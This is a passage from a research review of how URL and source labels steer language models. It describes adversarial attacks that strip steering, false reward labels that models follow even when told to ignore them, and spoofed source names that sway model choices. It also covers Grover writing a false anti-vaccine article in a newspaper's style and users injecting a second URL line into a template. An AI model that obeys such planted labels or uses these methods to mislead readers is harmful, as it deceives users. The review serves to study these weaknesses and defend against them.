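| Pythia, trained on steering instructions | Instruction in the prompt | 1.66 | 1.41 | 85% |
| Pythia, trained on feature labels | Labels in the prompt | 1.26 | 0.92 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Instruction in the prompt | 1.24 | 0.32 | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Instruction in the prompt | 1.22 | 0.24 | 19% |

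Prompt instructions lost most of their effect on the two released chat models. But the Pythia version trained on steering instructions scored higher than Mancelle-3B both before and after the attack, even though Pythia's control signal was ordinary text. The researchers point out that this comparison favors Pythia because its instructions had the same form in training and testing.

Stronger attacks did affect the two models differently. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning removed 21 of 47 concepts from that Pythia version, but only 2 of 37 from Mancelle-3B with features from examples. When the attacker could also use the target model's internal calculations to optimize the added input, Pythia's score fell to 0.56, while Mancelle-3B's was 1.06. In a smaller experiment, Mancelle-400M scored 1.25 to 1.50 after the attacks, and an ordinary model of nearly the same size scored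 at most 0.83.

These results are good evidence for the whole design, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the one-way channel. Mancelle also had feature labels throughout pretraining and was trained on documents with deliberate conflicts. None of the comparison models had the same labels written into its text throughout pretraining. Such a model would be the closest equivalent to URL steering, and comparing it with Mancelle would isolate the channel's effect.

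The study also tests learned features rather than URLs. Its argument for the design mentions Wikipedia and Reddit, but no experiment pairs Reddit text with a Wikipedia label.

Mancelle-3B needed strong steering. Castillo and colleagues multiplied the supplied features by a strength factor, and the concept score stayed close to its unsteered value of 0.27 up to a factor of 2. It reached 1.31 only at 6, the highest factor they tried. They acknowledge that this channel isn't completely secure either, because an attacker might manipulate the features that the model predicts for itself as it writes. They estimate that labeling enough text for a full training run without repeated data would take about half as much computation as pretraining.

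### When a user supplies a false label

A message board's URL lowered a MeCo model's benchmark scores by less than three points, but labels can have a far larger effect when they identify the correct answer.

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA. In training, the right option always carried the label "(Reward: 5)" and the wrong ones "(Reward: 0)". When the researchers moved the "(Reward: 5)" label to a wrong option at test time, the models chose that option on 97 to 100% of questions, compared with 12 to 16% for models tuned on the same questions without labels.

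The models trained on the labels still answered 72 to 78% of questions correctly on average when the labels were removed, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. Even when told to ignore the label, Qwen3 followed it on 97.0% of questions and Gemma on 100%. The researchers tried only one wording of that instruction, on one training run of each model.

Models followed the label more often when it had been more reliable in training. On ARC-Challenge, averaged over three training runs, Qwen3 followed a misleading label 5.3% of the time if the label had been right for half of the training questions, and 94.6% if it had always been right. In tests on mathematics questions that varied reliability in smaller steps, the rate of following reached about half its full level when the label had been right for roughly 86 to 94% of training questions.

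Part of this probably applies to URLs. The training answers were all correct, so accurate training data doesn't prevent reliance on a label. Reliance was strongest when labels were reliable, and URLs are very reliable labels of origin because a web crawler records the address from which it downloaded each page. The test method also works for URLs, since researchers can change or remove a URL while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed.

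Invented labels also offer a parallel to invented URLs. When models were trained on a nonsense label, "Florp", it controlled them as well as "Reward" did. When Jia and Wu changed the word only at test time, the learned response extended to new words, but its strength depended on the word. A Qwen3 model trained on "Reward" followed "Florp" on 80.7% of questions, "Temperature" on 54.7% and "Cost" on 23.3%.

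URL-conditioned models are much less likely to show this near-total obedience. The reward label revealed the answer, so a model could succeed in training without using the question. The news URLs that Mukherjee and colleagues studied indicate a country or an outlet, which doesn't determine the next sentence or whether it is true, so a model still has to use the preceding text to predict that sentence. Training also differed, since Jia and Wu used at most 8,000 multiple-choice questions, whereas a URL-conditioned model is trained on URLs with billions of tokens of varied text.

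An experiment with invented shops used a weaker association, which is probably closer to what a URL offers. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models to choose the better of two products. In 80% of the training pairs, the better product was labelled with the same shop's name. When two products later suited the request equally well, the models chose that shop's product 70 to 75% of the time, compared with about half the time before training. A source name that usually indicates the better option during training can therefore influence a model's choice even when the options are equally good.

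### False sources in documents the model reads

A chat model that searches the web reads many documents whose sources it can't verify. Here a URL can affect which documents the model uses or believes, but it doesn't set the style of the model's writing. The studies below tested general chat models that aren't known to have been trained with URLs above their documents.

Song and colleagues had 12 models choose products, hotels and research papers from real search results. They paired items that met the same requirements, then swapped the displayed sources but kept the titles and descriptions the same. Models chose an item more often when it carried the name of a source they already tended to favor. For products, the increase ranged from 19 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano to 65 with Llama-4-Maverick. The increase was 3 to 24 points for hotels and 9 to 21 for papers.

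The URL carried most of this information. When the researchers hid all signs of the source and then restored them in stages, showing the URL alone accounted for more than 80% of the change in nine of 11 models. Sources could also outweigh quality. In pairs where one item met one fewer requirement and the model chose exactly one item, it chose the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a favored source and the better one from a disfavored source, and 2% of the time when the sources were swapped.

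*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for news stories. Models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reports of 3,855 events, and swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed their choices. In separate tests, models usually treated an outlet's name and its web address alike if the two looked similar. When they looked different, the choice could change, as when GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name but 51% under its X address. The researchers warn that impersonators could exploit this dependence on appearance.

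The effect also occurs with images. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, gave image-reading models screenshots of news articles and changed only the outlet's name at the top. When one model was asked whether this was a credible news source, its probability of answering "yes" rather than "no" ranged from about 1% for the National Enquirer to 99.8% for The New York Times. A large effect is less surprising here than it would be for a question about the article's claims, because the question was about the source. Across seven models, an outlet's name, logo or bare domain could override evidence in the article, but a named author or the page layout did not. The strength of the override varied by model.

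Naming a source can also introduce bias unrelated to its reliability. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements. Attributing the statements to Chinese individuals lowered all four models' agreement scores, with the largest drop for DeepSeek Reasoner.

Telling a model to disregard the source is a weak defense. Khan and colleagues found that telling models not to favor any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. In a shopping test by Song and colleagues, telling five models that the URL had nothing to do with price changed their choices by at most 1.3 percentage points. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points, apparently because the models had been guessing the missing price from the shop's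 reputation.

A search tool, unlike the model, has a record of the address it contacted. It could display that address outside the document and mark any source named inside as unverified. It could also hide the address when only the content matters, but the model would then lose useful information about reliability. Neither step would remove false claims about the source from the document, and the model would still have to give more weight to the tool's label than to the author's claims.

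### Reputable addresses on false text

An operator can also use a source label to mislead readers. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built a news generator called Grover to study this risk. They trained it on 120 GB of articles from 5,000 news domains, each article divided into fields for the domain, date, authors, headline and body. Grover could generate any of these fields from the others. During training, they randomly left out some fields, and sometimes everything except the body, so that Grover would also work when fields were missing.

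In one published example, Grover wrote the body of an anti-vaccine article in the style of The New York Times. The operator supplied the newspaper's domain, which steered the style, along with a date and a false headline about vaccines and autism, which gave the article its claim. The finished article can sound like the newspaper even to readers who never see the URL.

To measure how convincing such text was, Zellers and colleagues had three people rate each of 400 articles, 100 from each of four groups. Articles from real propaganda sites averaged 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness. Grover's rewritten versions averaged 2.42, a statistically significant increase. For ordinary news, Grover's articles scored lower than those written by people.

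Grover wrote the propaganda articles under the propaganda sites' own metadata, so the ratings don't show that a reputable domain makes false text more believable. Grover's articles may have scored higher only because a model trained on mainstream news writes more polished prose than those sites do. The raters also judged whether an article sounded like it came from a trustworthy source, which depends more on style than on truth. A direct test would have the model write under both a propaganda domain and a reputable one, with the same headline and date, and then ask readers which claims they believed.

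Today's chat models can imitate a newspaper when simply asked to, so removing URL steering would do little to prevent this kind of misuse. Grover can also help detect machine-written articles. A version given 5,000 examples of Grover's output told them from human-written articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detector.

### An operator who writes the whole prompt

Spoofing matters much less when one person controls the entire prompt. For example, a researcher who wants 10,000 paragraphs in the style of an encyclopedia chooses the URL, writes the openings and discards bad samples. Nobody else can insert a competing URL, and everyone involved knows the URL is false. In all the URL experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, the researchers controlled the entire prompt, so their results don't depend on URLs being hard to fake.

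A company with outside users could keep some of this protection by fixing the URL in a template. The EPFL format encloses the URL in special tokens, which the company's software could prevent users from entering, but in the MeCo format a user could add a second URL by typing another line that begins with "URL:". Even if the software blocked a second URL, the user's text could still influence the output more than the template's URL does. The same problem arises when the operator pastes in an email to answer or a web page to summarize.

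Even with no outside text, the model's own output can weaken the URL's effect. If the model writes a joke into an encyclopedia article, further jokes become more likely. The URL alone doesn't prevent this, but an operator can catch it by checking the samples.

A fixed label can also change answers to unrelated requests. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five chat models a user's country along with requests where location was irrelevant. With the country in both the system prompt and a user profile, Llama 3.1-8B mentioned it in 31.7% of answers, compared with 0.04% when no country was given. When a user listed as being in Kyrgyzstan asked for a sentence containing certain vowel sounds, the model wrote about residents of Bishkek.

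The label's placement also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the country in 16.0% of answers when the profile came before the request, but in 3.8% when the location was in the system prompt. A URL could cause similar side effects. In one case, a medical site's address led a model to respond to a prompt about Paris with a list of medical discoveries.

A placeholder may not be neutral either. When Col and Chan replaced the country with "Unknown", Llama's rate of location references was still 0.48 to 2.86%, and some answers used the word as a place name, as in "the kingdom of Unknown". An operator who wants no particular source should therefore use the format the model was trained on for a missing URL.
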